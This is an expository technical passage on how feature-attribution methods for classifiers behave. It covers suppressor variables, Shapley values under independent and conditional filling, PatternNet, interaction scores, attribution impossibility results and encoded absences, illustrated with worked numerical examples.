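The noise d does not depend on y. In the calculations below, d has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and both values of y are equally common. The ideal score is x1 − x2, which removes the noise and leaves y, so the classifier is always right. The best possible classifier would be right 63% of the time using only x1, and 50% of the time using only x2, which is no better than guessing.

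If y is 1 and d is −3, then x1 is −2, x2 is −3, and the score x1 − x2 is 1. Weight times input gives −2 for x1 and +3 for x2, which correctly add up to the score. But x2, which is unrelated to the class, looks like evidence for it, while x1, the only informative input, looks like evidence against it.

In this example, among cases that belong to the class, x1 has a negative relevance score 37% of the time, and x2 has a positive score half the time. A suppressor variable can also have a larger weight than the informative input. If x2 recorded only half of the noise, its weight would have to be −2 to cancel the noise.

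A model may use an input that is statistically unrelated to the class, as it does with x2, and such an input may also belong to a minimal explanation.

### Why suppressor variables may mislead users

Haufe and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. People use relevance scores to check a model against expert knowledge, to discover new associations, and to decide what to change in the world.
2. All these uses presuppose that an input with a non-zero relevance score is statistically associated with the class.
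3. Many popular methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no such association.
4. A high score from these methods therefore doesn't justify the conclusions that people usually draw from it.

They call the requirement in the second step the statistical association property. It is necessary for a useful score but doesn't determine what size or sign the score should have.

A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with a disease might reject a good classifier after seeing a high relevance score for age. A doctor who doesn't know this might conclude that age contributes to the disease. Similarly, if a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, it may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing a sex-related difference from some other measurement. The relevance score alone doesn't show which.

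### Which methods give scores to suppressor variables

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that common methods give in a more general version of the example, where the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. For every unit of weight on x1, the best linear classifier puts a weight of −c·s1/s2 on x2, which is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated.

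The next table shows the results of several methods on the simpler example. The first row gives the classifier's weights, the next three describe the case with inputs −2 and −3, and the last three describe the classifier over all cases.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero | −2 | 3 |
| Basic LRP rule | −2 | 3 |
| z-plus rule | 0 | 1 |
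| Rise in mean squared error when the input's weight is set to zero | 10 | 9 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the input's values are shuffled | 20 | 18 |
| Covariance of the input with the score | 1 | 0 |

The z-plus rule does particularly badly here because it leaves out the negative product of x1 and gives the entire score to x2, which is unrelated to the class. LIME also fails, because its local linear model reproduces the classifier's weights. Counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change that would alter the decision, change x2 as much as x1, because the nearest point with a score of zero is (−2.5, −2.5).

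The rows on errors also affect how to interpret tests that remove the inputs with the highest relevance scores. Removing x2 harms this classifier almost as much as removing x1, so giving x2 a high score would improve a method's result on such a test.

Wilming and colleagues found that the methods that give x2 a score of zero all use the correlations in the training data. The simplest is the covariance of each input with the class score, which Haufe and co-workers proposed in 2014 and called the activation pattern. Another measures how much the average score varies with the value of one input.

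A user can also tell the two inputs apart by averaging signed contributions over many cases. Among cases in the class, the contributions of x1 average 1 and those of x2 average 0. But if the user drops the signs before averaging, the averages are about 2.5 and 2.4, and the two inputs look almost equally important.

### Benchmarks with known suppressor pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong noise pattern appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove noise from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers and ranked the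 pixels by the absolute value of each method's scores. They then measured how well each ranking put the informative pixels above the others, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

When the signal was strong, the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME and two methods based on shuffling inputs scored only about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the activation pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. In one data set that the researchers examined more closely, LRP and the shuffling methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only noise, than to the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

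Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds in 64-by-64-pixel images, and tested sixteen explanation methods on a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network. In some images the background noise varied independently from pixel to pixel. In others they smoothed it, so pixels outside a figure carried information about the noise inside it and could act as suppressor variables.

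Smooth backgrounds led to worse explanations in most cases, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the suppressor pixels. The largest difference occurred when the figures appeared at random positions and angles. But the researchers also adjusted the strength of the figures to reach a target accuracy. In this task the figures had a weight of 0.575 on independent noise and only 0.375 on smooth noise, so fainter figures may account for part of the difference.

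A simple edge detector beat nearly all the explanation methods on two of the tasks with smooth backgrounds, although it doesn't use the classifier and so can't explain it. It suited these images because their figures have fairly sharp outlines. Its success shows that the benchmark measures whether a method finds the informative pixels, not whether it describes the classifier.

### Filling in missing inputs independently or conditionally

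Shapley values depend on how one fills in the missing inputs. Independent filling replaces them with values drawn from the data without regard to the known inputs. Conditional filling draws only values likely given the known inputs. According to Wilming and colleagues' theoretical study, Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version when they introduced SHAP but approximated it with the independent version because the latter is easier to compute. Others later found ways to estimate the conditional version.

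The next table shows the average score for the case with inputs −2 and −3.

| Known inputs | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | −2 | −0.22 |
| x2 only | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x1** | −2 | 0.39 |
| **Shapley value of x2** | 3 | 0.61 |

With independent filling, the Shapley values are again −2 and 3. This method combines input values that never occur together. If x1 is −2, the noise must be −1 or −3, but independent filling also pairs x1 with an x2 of 0 or 5. The classifier's scores on these pairs can be far from 1 and −1, the only scores it produces on real cases.

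Conditional filling avoids such combinations. When only x2 is known, the average score is 0, which is correct because x2 carries no information about the class. When only x1 is known, its value of −2 gives an average score of −0.22, slightly favouring the wrong class. Adding x2 shows that the noise was −3 and raises the score to 1. The Shapley value of x2 is half of this gain, 0.61, which is higher than that of x1, the informative input. Conditional filling therefore doesn't satisfy the statistical association property either.

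In this example, conditional filling also never gives an input a score that counts against the correct class. The Shapley value of x1 is half the sum of the true y and the best guess of y from x1 alone. The Shapley value of x2 is half the difference, y minus that guess. The guess lies between −1 and 1, so if y is 1, neither value can be negative. How the total is split between the inputs also depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, the values would be 0.02 and 0.98 for the same case and the same classifier.

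Another drawback of conditional filling is that it can give a score to an input the model ignores. Suppose a simpler classifier uses x1 alone as its score. For the same case, independent filling gives −2 to x1 and 0 to x2. Conditional filling gives −0.5 to x1 and −1.5 to x2, because knowing x2 helps to predict x1. Janzing and co-workers argued in 2020 that conditional filling is flawed and that independent filling should be used to explain models. Independent filling is better for finding out which inputs the classifier uses, and conditional filling is better for finding out how much each input helps to predict the classifier's score.

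### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) divides an input into a signal, which varies with the model's output, and a distractor, which the model has to cancel. In the example, the signal is (y, 0) and the distractor is (d, d). When the inputs are −2 and −3, the signal is (1, 0) and the distractor is (−3, −3).

The weights do not show the direction of the signal. To remove the distractor, they must give it a total of zero, so they depend largely on the distractor's direction. If x2 contained twice the noise, the best weights would change from 1 and −1 to 1 and −0.5, although the signal would still be (y, 0). One therefore has to estimate the signal from data. For a linear neuron, the signal direction is

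a = covariance of each input with the neuron's output / variance of the output

In the example this gives (1, 0), because x1 has a covariance of 1 with the score, x2 has a covariance of 0, and the variance of the score is 1.

PatternNet passes these signal directions back through the network instead of the weights, and shows an estimate of the signal in the input. PatternAttribution passes back each weight multiplied by the corresponding element of the signal direction, and shows how much each part of the signal contributes to the score. Both give 1 to x1 and 0 to x2 in the example. PatternAttribution is also a form of deep Taylor decomposition that uses the distractor as the root. In the example, this root is (−3, −3), where the score is zero and only x1 differs from the actual input.

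Rectified linear units need a different estimate of the signal direction because their weights have to cancel the distractor only when the neuron is active. Kindermans and colleagues calculated separate directions for active and inactive neurons. They tested the estimates on VGG-16 by subtracting the estimated signal from each neuron's input and checking how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. In the higher layers, the direction of the weights was hardly better than a random direction. The linear estimate worked well in the convolutional layers but missed much of the signal in the dense layers, where separate directions did best.

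Another test replaced patches of photographs with their average colour, in order of relevance. PatternAttribution with separate directions reduced the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin. The linear estimate did worse than gradient times input, although it solves the two-input example exactly. This test doesn't show whether PatternAttribution avoids suppressor variables, because removing a suppressor variable also harms the model.

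In a later benchmark by Wilming and colleagues, which used 8-by-8 images, the heatmaps for single images closely matched the average heatmap and barely resembled the images they explained. The researchers concluded that the statistics of the training data may dominate these explanations. The two-input example shows how this can happen, because PatternAttribution always gives x1 the entire score and x2 nothing, whatever the noise. PatternAttribution is also one of the methods whose heatmaps converge in deep networks.

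Clark and colleagues found that both methods did well on the linear task but poorly on most non-linear ones, especially when the figures had no fixed position. The methods did best when both figures appeared in every image at fixed positions. This fits the idea that they learn an average picture of the signal, which is less useful when the signal's position varies.

### Local patterns

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal for non-linear models. The method first approximates the classifier near the case being explained with a linear model, for example using LIME. It then measures how each input varies with the linear model's output across nearby training cases. It uses this output instead of the true class because the aim is to explain the classifier rather than the task.

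In their main example, two hidden quantities, s1 and s2, determine the class. A case belongs to it if they have the same sign. The classifier receives three inputs:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

The model can recover the product of the hidden quantities by computing (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3). If s1 is 1, s2 is 2 and d is 3, the gradient of this score with respect to x1, x2 and x3 is (2, 1, −1), so it gives relevance to x3. PatternLocal gives the three inputs scores in the ratio 2:1:0.

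Whether the score is exactly zero depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues' derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set, but in a very small neighbourhood the inputs vary almost independently, and the scores are again roughly proportional to the slopes. If the noise and the hidden quantities all have a standard deviation of 1, and the method weights nearby cases with a normal curve whose standard deviation is also 1, the scores are proportional to 0.92, 0.58 and −0.17. The size of the suppressor variable's score relative to that of x1 falls from one half to about a fifth.

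This example also shows a problem with the statistical association property. On their own, x1 and x2 are as unrelated to the class as x3, because the class depends on the two hidden quantities together. A method that strictly followed the property would therefore score all three inputs zero. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in their linear benchmark that non-linear tasks need a better definition of which inputs are informative.

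On Clark and colleagues' images, PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks, but simple edge detectors did as well or better when the figures moved and the background was smooth. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings using images for which they knew the correct answer, which a user explaining a real classifier rarely has. PatternLocal also needs training data close to the case being explained, and a given position must have a similar meaning across images. Brain scans often meet this last condition, but ordinary photographs do not.

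### Should an explanation report what the model uses?

A defender of the older methods can accept all the proofs and still reject Haufe and colleagues' requirement, arguing that an explanation of a model should report what the model uses. The classifier in the two-input example uses x2, and without it, accuracy would fall from 100% to 63%. A user who is shown a score of zero for x2 would not learn this.

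Haufe and colleagues question whether it makes sense to say that such a model uses x2. If the noise changes from −3 to 0, both inputs rise by 3 and the score remains 1. x2 is needed to keep the score independent of the noise. But changing only the recorded value of x2 does change the score. If the noise is still −3 and the sensor for x2 fails and reads 0, the score falls from 1 to −2, and the classifier predicts the wrong class. For an engineer who wants to know what happens if that sensor fails, +3 is the correct relevance score for x2.

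Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations, and that a developer may want to find all the inputs a model uses in order to remove the unused ones. They object to using the same scores for medical or scientific conclusions. In their linear benchmark study, Wilming and colleagues also distinguish an input's influence on the model, which may help with debugging, from its association with the class. They suggest combining the two by keeping only inputs that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the class.

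A third input makes the difference between the methods clearer. Suppose x3 equals y, so it identifies the class perfectly, but the classifier ignores it and still computes x1 − x2. For the case with y = 1 and d = −3, the methods give these scores:

| Method | x1: used and informative | x2: used but uninformative | x3: unused but informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, independent filling | −2 | 3 | 0 |
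| Shapley values, conditional filling | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| PatternNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PatternNet has the statistical association property in this example, but it highlights an input that the model doesn't use. Someone who relied on it to check whether a hiring model used a protected attribute could wrongly conclude that it did. PatternAttribution combines the two senses of importance by multiplying the signal direction by the weight, so an input gets a nonzero score only if both are nonzero. But it gives both x2 and x3 a score of zero, even though changing x2 can reverse the decision and changing x3 can't.

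## Evidence that no single input carries

Two inputs can each be unrelated to the class and still determine it together. In PatternLocal's main example, the class depended on whether two hidden quantities had the same sign. A relevance method has to divide such a joint effect between the inputs, which loses information even when the function has only two inputs.

### AND, OR and exclusive-or

Suppose two binary inputs are both 1 and each has a baseline of 0. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one is. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from 0 to 1.

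| Function | Output with neither, one and both inputs | Effect of an input added first | Effect of an input added second | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The inputs of AND and OR receive the same scores, but if a classifier diagnoses a disease from two symptoms, ruling out one symptom overturns the diagnosis under AND and not under OR. The inputs of exclusive-or receive a score of zero, as do inputs that the model ignores, even though changing either one flips the output.

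Other methods that satisfy conservation have the same problem. The two inputs are interchangeable in all three functions, so a method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must give them equal scores. If the scores must also add up to the difference from the baseline's output, each input gets half of that difference, whatever the function does in between. For example, Integrated Gradients can explain exclusive-or in the smooth form x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each input falls steadily from 1 to −1, so it averages 0 and both inputs get a score of 0.

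Giving up conservation helps only partly. Gradient times input uses only the slopes at (1, 1). On the smooth forms of the functions, it gives each input a score of 1 for AND, 0 for OR and −1 for exclusive-or. Removing one input at a time gives the same values. These scores distinguish the three functions, but they make the inputs of OR look irrelevant, even though those inputs are the only reason its output is 1.

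*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists sensitivity among the usual axioms for relevance methods and describes it as requiring a nonzero score for any input that changes the prediction. Taken literally, that requirement fails for exclusive-or under both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues' original axiom applies only when the actual input and the baseline differ in a single input, so it does not guarantee nonzero scores when inputs matter jointly.

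### What scores that add up cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large group of methods can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer a model's behaviour. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear:

- A method is complete if it satisfies conservation relative to a baseline or to the average score over a set of background cases.
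- A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for the separate models.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem concerns questions such as whether the class score would rise or fall if a certain input increased a little. A user might answer by applying a rule to the relevance scores, for example that a positive relevance score means "rise". Any such rule has a worst-case rate of recognising models whose class score would rise, and another for models whose class score would fall. These two rates add up to no more than 1, the same total achieved by tossing a coin and ignoring the relevance scores.

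The set of possible models must be moderately rich, meaning roughly that a model's behaviour near the actual input does not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The idea behind the proof needs only one input. Let its baseline be 0 and its actual value 1, and compare two models:

- Model A computes x, so its score rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, and then falls with a slope of −1, so its score is also 1 when x is 1.

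A complete method must give the input a relevance score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. B is a simple model that a network with two rectified linear units can compute. By changing the curve between 0 and 0.9, one can combine either slope at x = 1 with any relevance score. For several inputs, one can add up one such curve per input, and linearity allows each to be treated separately.

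The difficulty therefore arises even without joint effects. Relevance scores that satisfy conservation describe the difference between a model's outputs at two points, and a flexible model's output can vary almost arbitrarily between and around those points.

The theorem has several limits. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so dividing an input's relevance score by the input's difference from the baseline gives the slope exactly. If the question is only about very small changes, the gradient answers it. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the input and recording the class score, once the user has defined the question. The theorem also covers only the worst case. It proves that misleading models exist within the model class but doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces one.

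### Single inputs and groups of inputs

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how badly separate scores fail on some very simple functions. It studies self-attributing networks, which compute a prediction as a sum of contributions from known sets of inputs. In the most basic version, each set contains one input.

To test the contributions, one starts with all inputs at zero and restores the actual values of a set S. The insertion error is the gap between the real effect and the predicted one:

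| f(S restored) − f(all zero) − sum of the contributions in S |

where the vertical bars denote the absolute value. The total error adds this up over all possible sets.

The lower bound concerns sums of two products that share some inputs. The smallest example is x1·x2 + x2·x3, which equals 2 when all three inputs are 1. Restoring only x1 and x2, or only x2 and x3, gives 1, and restoring any other incomplete set gives 0. No choice of three scores, one per input, can bring the total error below 2. The scores 0, 1 and 0 reach this minimum but violate conservation, since they add up to 1 instead of 2. The Shapley values, ½, 1 and ½, have a total error of 4.

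For longer products, bounds computed numerically grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The average error can still be small, because the number of sets doubles with every additional input. If d is the number of inputs and every score is zero, the total insertion error for this type of function is 2·2^(d/3), spread over 2^d sets. With 30 inputs, that is 2,048 over more than a billion sets, so the average error is tiny. But the zero scores are wrong for every set on which the function isn't zero, including the complete input being explained.

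The inputs in such products can be statistically independent, although the paper describes them as correlated. The bound depends only on the fact that the function multiplies them.

Assigning scores to groups of inputs can remove the error. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to bring both the insertion error and the corresponding deletion error to zero. In the example, the groups are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, and each contributes 1. Exclusive-or needs three groups, with contributions of 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and −2 for the pair. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist but doesn't provide a way to find them in a trained network.

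The paper's method, Sum-of-Parts, learns the groups. For a photograph, one trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches. An existing classifier, which stays unchanged, then scores each group for each class with the other patches blanked out. Another trained component assigns a weight to each group's class scores. The weights can't be negative, but the class scores can, so a group may count against a class.

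For comparison, relevance scores were used to choose a single group. Keeping only the fifth of each photograph that LIME scored highest raised the classifier's error on ImageNet-S from 9.7% to 32.7%. Some of this increase may come from the blanked-out patches, which make the images unlike those the classifier was trained on. The model with learned groups had the lowest errors among the self-attributing models tested on images and text. Within a group, the classifier is still as opaque as before, so a user learns that certain patches together supported "cat" but not how they combined.

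### Networks trained on logical gates

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested whether explanation methods can handle joint effects in trained networks. They generated 21 data sets from AND, OR and exclusive-or gates. Some data sets used a single gate, and others fed the outputs of several gates into a final one. Each also contained inputs that did not affect the correct label. Because they knew the formula behind each data set, they could work out which inputs were needed for each label.

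The study trained small convolutional networks and transformers, and based its main results on the roughly three quarters that classified every case correctly. It then applied 14 explanation methods. A method made an error if it scored a needed input below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over the classes, and what share of all inputs with information about the class fell below the same threshold.

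| Method | Cases with a needed input below the threshold | Informative inputs below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 22% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% | 22% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 26% |
| Shuffling an input's values | 35% | 28% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 36% |
| LRP | 46% | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 39% |
| Attention weights | 48% | 43% |

Even the best method made an error in about one case in four. All the methods had trouble with exclusive-or, as we would expect from the two-input calculation. Many also did worse when a decision required several inputs together than when any one of several was enough. Grad-CAM instead had more trouble with redundant inputs.

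KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, shouldn't have this much trouble with AND and OR. If a network computed these functions exactly, an irrelevant input would have a Shapley value of zero and the needed inputs would have positive values. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect the networks' numerical output is the cause. A network can give the right label every time while its output still shifts slightly with an irrelevant input. The network is then using an input that is unrelated to the label, so some of the apparent errors may accurately describe what the network does.

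The researchers also measured how strongly the scores of irrelevant inputs correlated with those of the other inputs. The inputs were independent, so a method that distinguishes the two kinds of input should show no correlation. Nearly all methods that work backwards through the network had high correlations. Grad-CAM and its relatives had intermediate correlations, methods that change the inputs and observe the output had lower ones, and attention weights had the lowest in almost every setting.

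This ranking of the families is weak evidence. Few of the correlations were statistically significant, and the paper gives the threshold as p < 0.5. Unless that is a misprint for 0.05, about half of all unrelated pairs would count as significant. The researchers left the measure out of their overall ranking. Its results also conflict with the error rates, where Integrated Gradients, which works backwards through the network, did much better than KernelSHAP, which doesn't.

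For each method, the researchers also tried keeping negative scores as they were, setting them to zero, and taking their absolute values, then chose whichever gave the fewest errors. Absolute values worked best for Integrated Gradients, which suggests that its negative scores often marked inputs that mattered. Setting negative scores to zero worked best for KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and LRP. Because the researchers used the same measure to choose the treatment and later to rank the methods, all the methods look somewhat better than they would in use.

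It is uncertain how much this matters for photographs and text. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that most real tasks resemble combinations of AND and OR, because an object's parts occur together, the object can appear in many places, and one input rarely cancels another. But they don't measure how often exclusive-or occurs in real data.

### Adding interaction scores

One response is to report a score for each pair of inputs in addition to the scores for single inputs. For two inputs, the interaction is the effect of both together minus their separate effects:

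interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

It distinguishes the three functions from the start of the section.

| Function | Separate effect of each input | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The table also shows how Shapley values lose this information. With two inputs, an input's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half the interaction. This is 0 + ½ for AND and 1 − ½ for OR, so the value is ½ in both cases.

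Scoring groups of inputs soon produces more scores than anyone can read. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million groups of three. Computing every group's score exactly would also require running the model on every possible subset of the pixels.

Scores for pairs can also have the same problem as scores for single inputs. Suppose a function outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1), the interaction of x1 and x2 is −2 if x3 is at its baseline of 0, and +2 if x3 is 1. The Shapley interaction index, a common way to extend Shapley values to pairs, averages the two and gives every pair a score of zero. Each single input has a Shapley value of ⅓, as it would for an AND of three inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller note that explaining an exclusive-or of n inputs requires scores for groups of n.

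A negative interaction can mean either that two inputs overlap or that one cancels the other. For OR, the interaction is −1 because each input alone would have been enough. Now suppose that a classifier of film reviews outputs 1 if the word "good" is present and "not" is absent, and 0 otherwise. The interaction is again −1, but here "not" cancels "good". A reader needs the separate effects to tell the two cases apart. These are 1 and 1 for OR, and 1 and 0 for "good" and "not". The sign of the interaction also depends on the baseline, since exchanging the actual and baseline values of one input reverses it.

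Schwenke and Atzmueller's experiments give some support for looking at pairs of inputs. They built simple classifiers that used the average relevance scores as weights, and checked how often these agreed with the original networks. With KernelSHAP's scores, agreement rose from 51% for single inputs to 67% for pairs, and with attention weights from 60% to 76%. But they made KernelSHAP's pair scores by copying its single scores, so that gain came from recording which values occurred together rather than from measured interactions. With SHAP-IQ, which does estimate interactions, agreement rose only from 53% to 61%. When they reduced its pair scores to one score per input, SHAP-IQ ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one in 52% of cases, more often than KernelSHAP did.

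### Ranking correlated inputs

Inputs can also be hard to separate because they carry nearly the same information. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal. The classifiers 3·x1 − x2 and −x1 + 3·x2 then give identical scores, so they fit any data equally well. If both inputs are 1, the relevance scores of x1 and x2 are 3 and −1 for the first classifier and −1 and 3 for the second. The pair contributes 2 either way, but whether x2 is evidence or counter-evidence depends on which classifier training happened to produce.

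DrakeCaraker, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 repository of computer-checked proofs and experiments, turns this observation into a theorem. No ranking of inputs by importance can meet all three of these conditions:

- It is faithful, so it agrees with the relevance scores of each model.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It decides every pair of inputs, without ties.

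The repository calls the third condition completeness, which is unrelated to conservation. The theorem assumes that different models can rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders. The proof is that a stable ranking must put the same input first for every model, so it contradicts at least one of them.

The proposed remedy is to average the absolute relevance scores over many retrained models, which makes interchangeable inputs tie. In the example, both inputs would get (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The average is stable but discards the sign, so it can't show that x2 counts for the class in some models and against it in others.

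The repository reports that 50 models retrained on a breast cancer data set produced 24 different lists of the three most important inputs. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings. The repository also derives a formula for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. If two inputs have correlation ρ, the one the model happens to rely on more gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, or about 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9.

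These results matter to people who use a ranking to draw conclusions about the data, such as which measurement best predicts cancer. They matter less for explaining one model's decision, because that explanation need not fit any other model. A single model can still have a faithful ranking without ties.

Some of the claims have been checked more thoroughly than others. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the central theorem, which is also short enough to check by hand. Lean has also verified the boosting formula, but only given the repository's assumptions about how boosted models divide importance among correlated inputs. The surveys are the project's own experiments, with published scripts that others can run. The repository lists the paper as a submission to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, so it has not yet passed peer review.

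## Evidence in what is absent from the input

A classifier of film reviews may treat "not" as cancelling "good". The absence of "not" is then part of why it labels a review as favourable, but a heatmap cannot show this because it colours only the words in the review.

Suppose a classifier scores a review as 2a − b, where a is 1 if "good" occurs and b is 1 if "not" occurs, and each is 0 otherwise. A review with "good" and without "not" scores 2, and adding "not" would lower the score to 1. Multiplying each weight by its input gives "good" a relevance of 2 and "not" a relevance of 0, the same as if the classifier did not use "not" at all.

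### Whether relevance scores can express absence

The score for b is zero because of the comparison the method makes, not because of the model. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, describes gradient times input as approximating how the output would change if the input were zero. Since b is already zero, setting it to zero would leave the output unchanged.

A baseline of a = 0 and b = 1 has a score of −1. The contributions are now 2 for a and −1·(0 − 1) = +1 for b, which add up to the difference of 3. SHAP also gives b a positive score if some of its background cases contain "not". If 30% of them do and the inputs are independent, b receives +0.3. Relevance scores can therefore express absence, although the size of the score depends on the baseline.

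A zero baseline can hide something more serious than a missing word. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a blood sugar level of 0, which is fatal. The article also considers a baseline that sets each input to the valid value farthest from its actual one. This would give b its +1, but the article objects that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original input and so doesn't represent missing information.

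Absent features are harder to score in photographs than in word counts. A list of word counts has an entry for "not" even when the word doesn't occur, but a photograph of an Irish setter has no pixels reserved for a spaniel's snout. If a photograph of a spaniel served as the baseline, the pixels of the setter's snout would receive a single score for both the presence of a setter's snout and the absence of a spaniel's.

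### How a network encodes an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A concept can be any family of input patterns with a common effect on the neuron, such as images of dog snouts. The neuron can also be an output, so the score 2a − b encodes the absence of b. The definition is broad, because any missing feature that would lower a class's score counts as an encoded absence.

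In a network of rectified linear units, the absence of a concept b can raise a neuron's activation only if b has a negative weight and the neuron has a source of positive activation for b to suppress. With the negative weight alone, ReLU(−b) is 0 whether b is 0 or 1. A bias can supply the positive activation, since ReLU(1 − b) is 1 when b is absent and 0 when b is present. Another concept can also supply it, as in ReLU(2a − b), where the absence of b makes a difference only if a is present.

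If a neuron's response to a missing feature comes from a bias, the usual heatmap can be empty. At b = 0, the neuron ReLU(1 − b) outputs 1, but weight times input gives b a score of 0 and attributes the whole output to the bias. If the response comes from another concept, the heatmap shows only that concept. Photographs of Irish setters rarely contain a spaniel's snout, so a negative weight on such snouts rarely has any effect in the images people normally use to explain "Irish setter".

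Hesse and colleagues therefore propose two changes. The first is to compute relevance scores for a class on images of other classes. In a photograph of a spaniel, the snout can receive a negative score for "Irish setter", just as b receives −1 for a review with a = 0 and b = 1.

The other change is to feature visualisation, which normally searches for inputs that maximise a neuron's activation. The modified version searches for inputs that minimise the activation, measured before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. For 2a − b, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the minimum is at a = 0 and b = 1, so the search finds "not" without "good".

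Neither algorithm is new, but earlier work had not used them to find absences. Both show what would count against a class in general, so to explain the classification of a particular photograph of a setter, a user still has to check that the spaniel's snout is missing from it.

### A motion detector and a green pixel

The first experiment used a small network modelled on how fruit flies detect motion, with weights set by hand. One unit responds to left-to-right motion and another to right-to-left motion. The first output subtracts the second unit from the first, and the second output averages them. If each unit responds with 1 to motion in its direction, a left-to-right sequence gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, and a sequence with motion in both directions gives 0 and 1.

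For the first output, Integrated Gradients and the most activating image patch showed only left-to-right motion. On the sequence with both motions, the right-to-left motion received negative relevance for the same output. The least activating patch also showed right-to-left motion.

They then trained a network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Every image also contained 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels, which were unrelated to the class. The usual heatmap for "no green pixel" highlighted these unrelated pixels because they supplied the positive activation. The green pixel appeared in the heatmap, with negative relevance, only when the researchers explained the "no green pixel" class for an image that had one.

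With only two classes, a user could have learned much the same from the ordinary heatmap for "green pixel". The two outputs had roughly opposite weights, so a pixel that lowered one score raised the other. The proposed change is more useful when there are many classes and only a few of them have the missing feature.

### Absences in networks for photographs

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in three trained image classifiers. For each channel (one feature map) or neuron near the end of the network, they collected the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The table shows averages over all channels or neurons. The values for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, come from a different measure, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

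| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

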